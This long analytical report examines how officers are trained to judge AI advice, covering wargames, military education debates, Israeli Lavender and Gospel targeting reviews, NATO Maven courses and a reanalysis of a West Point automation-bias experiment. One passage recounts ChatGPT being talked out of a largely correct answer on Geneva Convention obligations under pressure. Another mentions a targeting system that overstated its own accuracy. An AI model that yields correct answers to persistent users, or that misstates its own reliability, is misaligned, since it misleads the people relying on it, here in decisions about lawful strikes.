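The university accepts one reason for working without AI, which is that an enemy may jam or damage the networks it runs on. Planning by hand first also helps when the networks are working, because it preserves the manual skills that Bainbridge worried about and gives the staff an answer to compare with the AI's.

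In a wargame this could be simple. Before running a turn, the staff would write down the ship losses and fuel use they expect and the enemy's most likely move. They would then explain every large difference between their predictions and the agent's. In the November game, such a list would have shown whether the supply planners had miscalculated the fuel or had never thought about that base. It would also have made it harder for them to convince themselves afterwards that they had expected the agent's answer.

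Spending ten minutes on estimates before each 20-minute turn would cut the number of turns in three hours from nine to six. That seems worthwhile in a classroom, where the purpose is to learn, but harder to justify in a headquarters under attack.

*Designing AI Integration*, by Noll and McConnell, draws on the chess champion Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. This is a reason for schools to teach process. Chess players find out at the end of every game whether their process worked, but a staff college has to create its own test, with an opposing team or a planted error.

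### The specialists

The Army is also training a small group of officers to understand AI in depth through a new specialty, 49B, in AI and machine learning. It planned to choose the first officers from volunteers in January 2026 and move them into the specialty by the end of September, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. Sampson (2025) reports in *Army stands up AI machine learning career field for officers* that they receive graduate-level teaching and hands-on work, and that the Army may later admit warrant officers, its technical experts.

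The Naval Postgraduate School offers officers master's degrees in AI. The school and the Air Force have also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a fellowship in which Marines spend five months on a project approved by a senior officer. One early project built agents to automate much of the equipment-buying process. The first class finished in January 2026, and Christopher Clark, the Marines' AI lead, called it a "huge success", according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026).

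In June the U.S. Marine Corps selected three people for the third group of its artificial intelligence fellowship with the Naval Postgraduate School (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2026). With groups this small, most headquarters will never have a fellow. Specialists can still help officers they never meet by measuring how often a tool errs in particular conditions and sending out the figures. But an officer who approves a target at night has to remember the relevant figure and act on it, so everyone else still needs training.

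### How much technology to teach

Brig. Gen. Matthew Tracy, the president of Marine Corps University, and the scholar Benjamin Jensen are moving the university's teaching towards classified material, advanced wargames and experiments with AI. In *The Next School of War*, Jensen and Tracy (2026) complain that students spend more time on the Peloponnesian War than on modern war plans. They would keep seminars on history and international relations but make the practice of warfighting the main focus.

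Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle?*, argue that unless courses get longer, every hour added for technology is taken from strategy and history. Their example is Jan Bloch, a writer who declared in 1901 that new weapons had made military history useless. Bloch had studied the American Civil War and correctly predicted from it that firepower and trenches would prevent decisive battles. But he also thought that nations could not endure a modern war for more than a few months, a mistake that a wider reading of the same war might have corrected.

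The argument does bear on AI advice, although one example picked in hindsight cannot settle how to divide a timetable. An officer could check every number in a plan and still approve an operation that serves no political purpose. But reading Thucydides will not help anyone notice that a missile salvo is too small. The November wargame largely avoided the conflict over timetable hours because it replaced a dice game. Ferguson and Rogers accept that AI may justify changes of this kind in the hours already set aside for tactics and operations.

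Jensen would go further and use the schools to train AI agents as well as officers. In CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, he proposes recording students' plans, decisions and corrections and using the best of them to improve the agents. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answers people have preferred. The danger is that instructors may prefer plans that follow doctrine neatly, and the agents would then learn to match that preference. If the Army also kept every case in which a student accepted or rejected an agent's advice, and later worked out whether the advice was right, it could estimate both error rates in the earlier formula, *b* and *r*.

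### Whether officers will learn to think without AI

James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, wants AI in every part of the curriculum. In *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), he proposes that AI systems teach the basics for two hours a day, several days a week, and let students advance only when they show proficiency. Professors would mostly coach, and students would spend the rest of the day on wargames, planning and research. Lacey thinks it makes sense to fear that AI will harm critical thinking in high-school pupils, but not in officers near 40, because they can already read and write and know that AI makes things up.

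Lacey gave his students about four hours of AI instruction, then asked them how they used AI. They reported arguing with chatbots after class, building an agent that negotiates like Henry Kissinger, and summarising their readings. Several wrote that AI had improved their thinking. They may be right, but they were answering a teacher who is openly enthusiastic about AI, and people are poor judges of whether their thinking has improved.

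Lacey also cites a private school in Texas where children learn from AI for two hours a day and get very high test scores, and a Harvard study in which physics students learned more in less time with an AI tutor. Both examples are better evidence that AI can teach than that students should use it for assignments, because a good tutor makes the student solve the problem, while a chatbot will write the essay if asked.

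Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, also wants AI in the classroom, but with regular checkpoints where students work without it, such as written tests, discussions and oral exams. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (Woessner, 2025), he recalls that students at the Army War College readily questioned their classmates but showed a "strange type of deference" to AI. In his account, the AI's balanced tone would frame a debate and steer students towards one side. This is one teacher's recollection, but it describes over-reliance among experienced officers, whom Lacey considers safe from it.

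Woessner writes that colleges should not ban AI, and the checkpoints in this "middle way" would run alongside assignments that use it. Lacey wrongly portrays the proposal as keeping AI from students until they have mastered the basics. RealClearEducation's *The Limits of A.I. in Military Education* (2026) summarises Woessner's later restatement, which again rejects both a ban and free use. Lacey and Woessner actually disagree on a narrower question, whether a college must ever find out what its students can do without AI.

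Oral exams are a good way to test what students understand, and Woessner has seen students fail them. But AI can make these exams less reliable. According to Woessner, Lacey described a student whose AI predicted the questions on the Marine college's oral exam. Students can rehearse answers to predicted questions, so examiners learn more from follow-up questions.

One of Woessner's own examples points to a different danger, that a confident user may talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. Woessner asked ChatGPT whether a country must still obey the Geneva Convention if its enemy ignores it and murders millions of civilians. ChatGPT said it must, but after a long argument conceded that gross violations do affect the other side's obligations. Woessner concludes that correcting a chatbot is hard work even for an experienced academic. But ChatGPT's first answer was apparently mostly correct,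 and close to the standard legal view. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists as customary law the rule that the duty to respect humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity. Scepticism alone would not protect an officer from this danger, because a chatbot that changes its answer under pressure may also do so for someone who wants a strike to be legal.

In *Change or Just Cheating?* (2026), Devine, an Army instructor, and Graham, a recent graduate, write that several officers admitted generating papers or exam answers with AI, and that some had spent more time fooling AI detectors than composing their own thoughts. They concede that firm evidence is limited because such cheating is hard to prove. Even so, the admissions weaken Lacey's argument that adult professionals can be left to decide for themselves.

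They propose two kinds of assessment. In one, students analyse an event as it unfolds and defend their findings in a live discussion, where a prepared text is of little use. In the other, instructors grade how well students combine their own judgement with an AI agent's help. They also propose assigning less reading, because overloaded students are more likely to cheat. But this could weaken the live discussions, since officers would have less knowledge to draw on.

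In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia cite civilian studies in which people who let AI do their thinking engaged less and remembered less. They conclude that teachers should keep students mentally active while they work with AI, and do not call for a ban.

Lacey's strongest point may be that almost all war college students have spent their whole careers without AI, so they already have the independent experience that Woessner wants to protect. That will become less true every year. Joyce told the U.S. Army that the captains now coming to the staff college are further along in using AI than the students already there. When they reach a war college about ten years later, some may never have written a plan without AI.

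## How other armed forces prepare their officers

Israeli intelligence analysts were reviewing an AI system's target suggestions in 2021, five years before the US Army had a standard operator course for Maven. Soldiers have told reporters a good deal about how such reviews went during the war in Gaza, but much less about their training. NATO has announced several Maven courses since 2025, but the experience it describes comes mostly from exercises.

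### The Israeli procedure on paper

The Israeli army has used two main systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects that may belong to an armed group, and Lavender deals with people. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) updated in October 2026, sets out the official procedure. A trained and authorised analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion and decide whether the object or person is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. All intelligence officers must follow the procedure, which is part of their training, but the army does not say how long that training lasts or describe any test.

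In the last stage, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review the suggested targets in a "target room", according to the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026). The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan therefore regard the AI tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

The tools gave officers far more suggested targets to review. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, estimated in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, put the figure much higher, at 100 a day. Even on Mimran's estimate, the rate rose about fiftyfold. Unless the army added reviewers almost as fast, each suggestion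 would get less attention.

### What the reviewers described

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave a very different account in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024). They said the AI system Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. From then on, the officers said, they could treat Lavender's choice of a junior militant almost as an order. They checked only that the target was a man, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each.

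The army denies this. It told the magazine that an analyst had to examine each target independently, and it says Lavender is a database, not a list of people to attack. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify what they said.

A later Washington Post investigation, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, found more variation in vetting times, which ranged from three minutes to five hours per recommendation. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the army called its target factory. At the start of the war, the army reduced the pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that in the Gaza division, people who were "poorly trained" in the technology sometimes attacked human targets without any corroboration. Although this is a single anonymous account, it is the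 most direct evidence that poor instruction affected strikes.

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, consider the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect", and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The Post's reporting supports them only partly. The decision times it reports start at three minutes, but another of its sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as +972's officers described. Practice may have differed between units and from week to week. But the army acknowledges no exceptions to its procedure, so its account and the officers' cannot both be right about the junior militants.

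### Measuring the machine but not the reviewers

If the officers' account of the sample is accurate, the army sensibly measured the tool's accuracy in the war it was fighting and told users the result. A random sample of 300 names gives an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points. The mistake was to treat 90% as a fixed property of Lavender. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 10,000 names pass the original threshold and 90% of them are right, and lowering the threshold adds 10,000 more, of which 60% are right. Accuracy over the whole list would then be 75%, but the officers would still think it was 90%.

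The sample may also have missed some kinds of error. Somebody who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition of an operative, they would have counted such workers as correct identifications. Another error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, because the army could then follow the wrong man even if Lavender was right about the militant.

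The army does not appear to have tested the reviewers in the same way, but the earlier formula gives an idea of how much the check for men could help. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the women and passes the 80 men, so *b*, the chance of accepting wrong advice, is 80%. It rejects no correct advice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, according to +972's sources. Errors fall from 100 to 80, so the check is useful oversight by the formula, but it does not protect any man whom Lavender has marked by mistake.

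Longer reviews would have been possible, though slow. If 300 soldiers each worked 12 hours a day, they could review 37,000 names in about 51 days at five hours per name, or in about half a day at three minutes per name. These soldiers had other work too, so the real times would be longer. How carefully they could review each name depended on how soon commanders wanted targets, and the senior officer recalled superiors shouting for more. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias and pressure both contributed to the hurried checks. Instructors can warn analysts about automation bias but can do little about pressure from their superiors.

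Some of the officers defended the quick checks. One said that verifying a target was worth the time only if the target was a senior commander. But according to two of +972's sources, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, so a mistaken strike could kill a whole family even when the supposed target was junior. The army says it weighs the expected civilian harm of every strike individually.

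### Knowing Arabic

The best descriptions of people catching mistakes come from AP, which interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army for a February 2025 investigation. In one case, translation software confused the grip of a grenade launcher with a payment, because Arabic uses the same word for both. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but an intelligence officer who happened to be there noticed it. The error could have put people on target lists for talking about money.

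The same officer found that the system had marked high-school students as potential militants. The only evidence in their files was an exam list, a spreadsheet of at least 1,000 names titled "finals" in Arabic. The officer only had to open the attachment and be able to read it to see this, without knowing how the model worked.

The Israeli army told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. But according to the Washington Post, Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that built many of the tools, had cut its Arabic specialists. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its audits had also found that some language software failed to understand slang. With fewer Arabic specialists, the unit was less able to catch such errors, even as it relied more on the software.

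Later reviewers could not easily make up for this. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes posed the same problem. Several layers of review give little protection if each reviewer assumes that the previous one checked the source.

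The officer in AP's report also worried that colleagues, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions when pressed to find targets quickly. Mimran told AP that some people might be "afraid to go against the machine" in case they turned out to be wrong. That fear is probably stronger in a 19-year-old conscript than in a reservist with years of experience, and a lecture on automation bias would not remove it. Commanders might do more to reduce it by visibly backing analysts who reject a suggestion, even when the analysts are mistaken.

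### An experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel

Some experimental evidence suggests that military personnel distrust algorithms rather than defer to them. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which decreased when users were shown more about the basis of a recommendation. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though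 Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is important because it comes from military personnel rather than students or the general public. It shows that being in the military and getting advice on a screen do not by themselves make people defer to a machine. But it compares how people treat advice from two sources and does not measure how well they detect bad advice. Someone who approves nearly all recommendations from human analysts and slightly fewer from software counts as averse to software, but may not be checking either. For the same reason, a rise in approvals after people see more detail is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

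The participants also had no superior demanding more targets, and nobody had told them that the army had sampled the system and found it 90% accurate. If the reports from Gaza are right, such demands and assurances encouraged officers to approve names quickly. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, because people who would hesitate on their own may go along with a machine once their organisation has told them to.

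Grief and anger can also affect decisions about strikes. A commenter on Schneier's post noted that, according to the paper's tables, participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. One of the officers quoted by +972 gave a similar reason for preferring Lavender, saying they trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a good argument for machine advice, but it is weaker if the same angry soldier then has 20 seconds to review the system's recommendation.

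### Ukrainian drones and a Chinese view of Maven

Ukraine uses software such as Delta to combine and search battlefield data and to provide recommendations, as Kahn and colleagues describe. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times in March 2026 always leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, one of these companies, said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

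Such an obvious weakness is useful for training, because an operator whose software regularly misses camouflaged vehicles is constantly reminded to look for them and gets practice at finding them. A staff officer whose software is right 98% of the time gets no such reminders or practice. But the makers want to change this. Matviyuk supports reducing how much of a drone operator's job is done by a human, and if the software becomes able to detect camouflaged vehicles, operators will lose the practice that lets them judge it. Courses would then have to provide the examples of failure that operators now see every day at the front.

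The Chinese military writers Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin credit the US military's Maven system with cutting the time from detection to strike to minutes. They also warn that in intense fighting its mass of output may overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient, and that jamming, city buildings and decoys reduce its accuracy. Their article on China Military Online, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), first appeared in October 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces.

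The article is poor evidence about Chinese officers because it is about American weaknesses, and it comes from writers with an obvious reason to look for flaws. Still, it describes a different problem from automation bias. An overloaded commander may trust the system as much as it deserves and still miss an important alert. Teaching that officer to question every recommendation would make the overload worse, so a course would also have to teach which outputs to ignore.

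### NATO's Maven courses

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, partly because of generative AI, according to its Joint Warfare Centre. It bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and staff first used it in an exercise that May. The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which runs NATO's largest exercises, held training for more than 100 people in August, with one version for general users and another for developers (*The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). Its exercise teams had another session on AI tools in January 2026 (*Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises*, 2026).

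Another headquarters, the NATO Rapid Deployable Corps – Italy, finished its Maven course on 22 January 2026, a week after troops began deploying for Steadfast Dart 26 (NRDC-ITA, 2026). It was about to lead the alliance's reaction force in the exercise, which involved about 10,000 personnel from 11 countries. As with the American unit in Puerto Rico, staff could use their lessons almost at once but had no time to repeat any that had not worked. In its announcement, NRDC-ITA credits the course with giving staff "critical skills" but does not include the course's length or any test results.

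NATO's Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June (SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). By then or soon after, it had more than 10,000 users and a central team of eight, which was due to double in size, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. With over 1,250 users for each team member, most teaching has to happen online or in users' own headquarters.

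The team's director, the American colonel Arnel David, is relying on online training to produce more people who can build applications. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, an interview from before January 2026, David said NATO had already created hundreds of such builders. But in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), he expected to have hundreds by the end of the year. The number of applications is also uncertain. The AFCEA article gives a total of under 50, while Janes (2026) reports David's statement that builders had deployed more than 50 during 2025. The counts may use different definitions. At 50 a year, a user who took a course in January would find about 25 unfamiliar applications by July.

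David prefers to test software in exercises before the member states agree on standards for it. This gets working tools to headquarters sooner and shows instructors what users struggle with, but it also leaves instructors without a settled version to teach. The underlying model can change too, since the platform can run any AI model and already supports ones from France's Mistral and America's Meta.

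NATO's team tries to prevent some errors through software design. David told Defence iQ that the team is building an audit trail that shows where each piece of information came from, how software processed it, and when and in which application it changed. Israeli commanders apparently had no such trail for algorithmic findings. Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, the team's AI chief, gave AFCEA the example of a commercial image that its owner has marked "not for targeting". The software can keep the image out of the targeting process, so that "you can't even make the mistake anymore". This works better than telling officers to check the licence, as long as somebody has marked the image correctly. Users still have to learn to open the audit trail, just as AP's officer had to open the spreadsheet.

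Changes to the exercises may make such checking harder to teach. Maj. Gen. Ruprecht von Butler, the Joint Warfare Centre's commander, told NTSA, an American training and simulation association, that assessing a large exercise takes 200 to 250 people, and that AI could reduce this to 20 or 30. In this year's Steadfast Deterrence, the centre also tested using Maven to write parts of the scenario and generate the enemy's responses. Von Butler says assessment will still need human judgement. But if Maven helps write the scenario, simulate the enemy and assess the result, a staff that trusts it too much may never see evidence that it was wrong.

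Political decisions may also make some operator training obsolete. AFCEA reported that the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative to Palantir's software within two years, and that France had tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. An officer who moves between a national headquarters and a NATO one may have to learn two systems. The habit of asking how old a report is and who produced it will be useful on both, which is a reason to teach it in staff colleges as well as in operator courses.

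### Conscripts, career staff and central schools

Israel and NATO train different people for different conditions. Many Israeli analysts are conscripts or reservists, and in 2023 they had to learn during a war. NATO's headquarters mostly have career officers, who have more experience of planning and intelligence but soon move to another posting. The Israeli army can teach everyone one procedure in one language, while NATO has to teach staff from 32 countries whose forces vary widely in their experience with digital systems.

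Israel is centralising further by creating an AI division called Bina, which will take over most of the army's AI units and its software school, according to Calcalist. A new course at the army's computing school lasts six weeks and had 20 graduates in its second class, according to Ynet's *Meet the IDF's new AI researchers reshaping military intelligence and operations*. Like the American builder courses, the course trains people to develop AI tools for other units, but it is far longer than any of them.

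The people who use such tools need different lessons. Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* describes software that transcribes all the army's radio traffic, so that brigade commanders can ask an AI system a question instead of requesting a status report. This saves time, but a junior officer giving a report can add that one company has been silent for an hour. Software that searches transcripts may have nothing to retrieve about that company. Commanders would have to learn to ask which units the answer leaves out.

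Neither the IDF's account of its procedure nor NATO's course announcements report how well users detect errors after training. NATO gives numbers of users and participants. The Lavender sample, if it took place as +972's sources described, tested the software, and *Black Box Warfare* measured willingness to approve strikes. The Israeli army could measure error detection more directly with a case it already has. An instructor could give trainees the file of a student whom the system had marked as a militant, with the exam list attached as a spreadsheet, and count how many open the spreadsheet before they approve the target.

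## The West Point experiment on accepting wrong advice from AI

An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point provides the closest thing to a published error rate for military users. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft with help from an adviser that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young people from an earlier public survey and found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. The comparison does not show that the cadets' training caused the difference.

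### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. Everyone started with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback.

Participants then completed ten rounds, five easier and five harder. They had ten or seven seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds they might not see one of the three features at all, so they could not be sure of the answer.

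After participants gave their first answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still being tested and trained. The screen then reminded participants of their first answer and let them keep or change it. The combinations of adviser, description, and right or wrong advice made eight versions of a round. In a ninth version, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. Each round used one of the nine versions at random.

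The experiment simulated AI advice with a sentence on the screen calling the aircraft friendly or enemy. This let the researchers decide when the advice was wrong, but participants could examine only the picture and the guide, not any reasoning behind the advice. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes the cadets' mistakes as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the cadets did not use a chatbot.

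The cadets came from an international relations course required of all West Point cadets, so they were not all engineers or AI enthusiasts. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 45% completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The survey took a median of 12 minutes. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues kept only respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

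### Three ways to count the errors

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 20 times, and members of the public did so 143 times. How the two groups compare depends on the denominator used for these counts.

Kahn and colleagues' headline figures are that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. But the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Their statistical model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, so its rates are about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

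Even in some of these rounds, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. Kahn and colleagues do not give the most revealing rate, which would count only rounds in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It can be roughly estimated from the practice rounds, in which cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
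|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Wrong AI advice only (estimate) | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Wrong AI advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The cadets did better than the public on every measure, and the gap on the last one is wider than the headline suggests. The model's 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so they do not overlap. But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, so its exact value is uncertain.

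A commander would also want to know how often an officer's final answer repeats the AI's mistake. This is *b* in the earlier formula, and it includes cases in which the officer had already made the same mistake independently. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, they were already wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice. Adding the 20 rounds in which cadets switched to the wrong answer gives 79, or about 31%. The same calculation for the public gives about 66%. The AI did not cause the participants' initial mistakes, but participants who had made them could not catch the AI's mistake. A cadet who resists bad advice 90% of the time may therefore still repeat three in ten of the AI's errors, and could reduce that share by getting better at recognising aircraft.

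### Why the "algorithm aversion" figure is unreliable

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Both conclusions probably result from a counting problem.

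The paper describes its analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But its totals, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are far too large for that, and seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the participant disagreed with it. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions had AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560. Both figures are close to the paper's totals.

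This matters because Kahn and colleagues count participants as following advice only if they switch to it. If a cadet correctly said "enemy", the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer, the round would count as rejecting correct advice. The AI's advice was right in about half of the rounds, or about 258, so 229 real rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly 90% of the correct advice. It is much more likely that in most of those 229 rounds the cadet already had the right answer.

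The practice scores again allow a rough estimate of how often each group refused correct advice when its first answer was wrong. At 77% accuracy, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds with right advice. In the other 59, the AI could have corrected them, and they refused in about 30, or half. The public would have started with the wrong answer in about 382 rounds and refused the correction in about 304, or 80%. These estimates could be well off, because the timed rounds were harder than practice and the split between right and wrong advice was not exactly even. But they show that two groups with the same 45% could have behaved quite differently.

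If this reading of the totals is correct, the experiment does not show that cadets share the public's aversion to algorithms, and they may be less averse. It also cannot show that aversion was more common than over-reliance. These counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that the two problems may need different remedies, though the suggestion may be true. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. They could settle the matter by using their existing data to make a table of only the rounds in which the AI disagreed.

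### Trusting a well-tested adviser

The cadets also paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates, 11.7% and 11.4%, were almost the same. (These figures cover both human and AI advisers. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparison is more reliable than the levels.)

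Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The response was sensible, since a tested system usually deserves more trust than an untested one. But in this experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, and participants apparently got no feedback after the practice rounds that could have shown them this. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability rather than to reliability they had observed. The experimental Air Force targeting system that greatly overstated its own accuracy would probably have fooled them too.

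The cadets switched at similar rates whether the adviser was a human (6.1% of rounds) or an AI (6.5%). The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more willing to approve a strike when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI. The stakes may explain the difference, because the Israelis were deciding on strikes that might kill civilians, while the cadets were labelling a picture. A commenter on Schneier's post about the Israeli study wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The same doubt applies to the cadets, whose course director had invited them to take part.

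The experiment is also too short to show how trust develops. The average cadet received wrong AI advice in an easier round about once. Over-reliance tends to grow as people see a system give good advice, and a staff officer may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. The cadets' 8% is therefore the rate for first use of an unfamiliar system, and the rate could be considerably higher after a month of using a good one.

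The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which the machine raises no alert. The only rounds without advice were the control rounds, in which participants could not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues mention this limitation.

### Whether training made the difference

West Point says all its cadets learn to work with AI tools and some go further. Its academic theme for 2024–25, the year of the experiment, was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Even cadets who study English or politics learn about military technology, because all of them will become Army officers. They also take basic military training and classes such as Introduction to Warfighting.

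Some of this plausibly helped. Cadets expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to take the limits of AI seriously. They were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and they did not share the public's belief that it is more accurate than people. Members of the public who agreed that AI is more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

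But the researchers did not assign the cadets to training. The cadets had applied to West Point and been admitted, so they may have differed from other young people before their first class. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. Defense One's headline made a much stronger claim, but Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told the site only that the study suggests training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

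A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Guessing would get half of the practice rounds right, and the public got only 52%, even with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback. Many of them must have been guessing, either because they had not understood the guide or because they did not care. Someone who is guessing may reasonably switch when an adviser disagrees. Cadets who could see that the wing tips matched the guide had a much better reason to keep their answer.

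Kahn and colleagues tried to rule this out by including each person's practice score in their model. The cadets still did better, and the score predicted nothing. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, since someone who guesses will get four or five right nearly one time in five. Another problem is that the model counts how often participants abandon a right answer, and weak participants have fewer chances to do this because they often start with a wrong one. If they also give in more often when they start with a right answer, the two effects could cancel out and make skill look irrelevant.

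The index of AI background, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, also predicted nothing in the model. This counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets, because people who knew more about AI should then have made fewer errors in every group. The evidence is not decisive, since the index records things like programming experience and use of translation software, which are unlikely to teach people to reject a bad identification. The model also tested for a straight-line relationship, whereas the earlier study had found a curve.

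The surveys were also three years apart, which makes them harder to compare. In 2022 few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and by May 2025 many had seen one make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the extra years of exposure. In the quiz on AI, 14% of the cadets answered both questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of everyone surveyed in 2022. Doubts about AI's accuracy could also have spread outside West Point during those years.

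The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public group, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The public group came from nine countries and most had presumably joined through a polling company, while the cadets were answering for their own academy. A better comparison would test cadets in their first week and again in their final year, alongside students at a similarly selective civilian university. Even then, only randomly assigning cadets to AI classes could separate the effect of those classes from the effect of the rest of their four years at the academy.

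### The nine-country study and the danger of a little knowledge

The public data came from Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They theorized that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it about right. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses before the experiment and used the same aircraft task.

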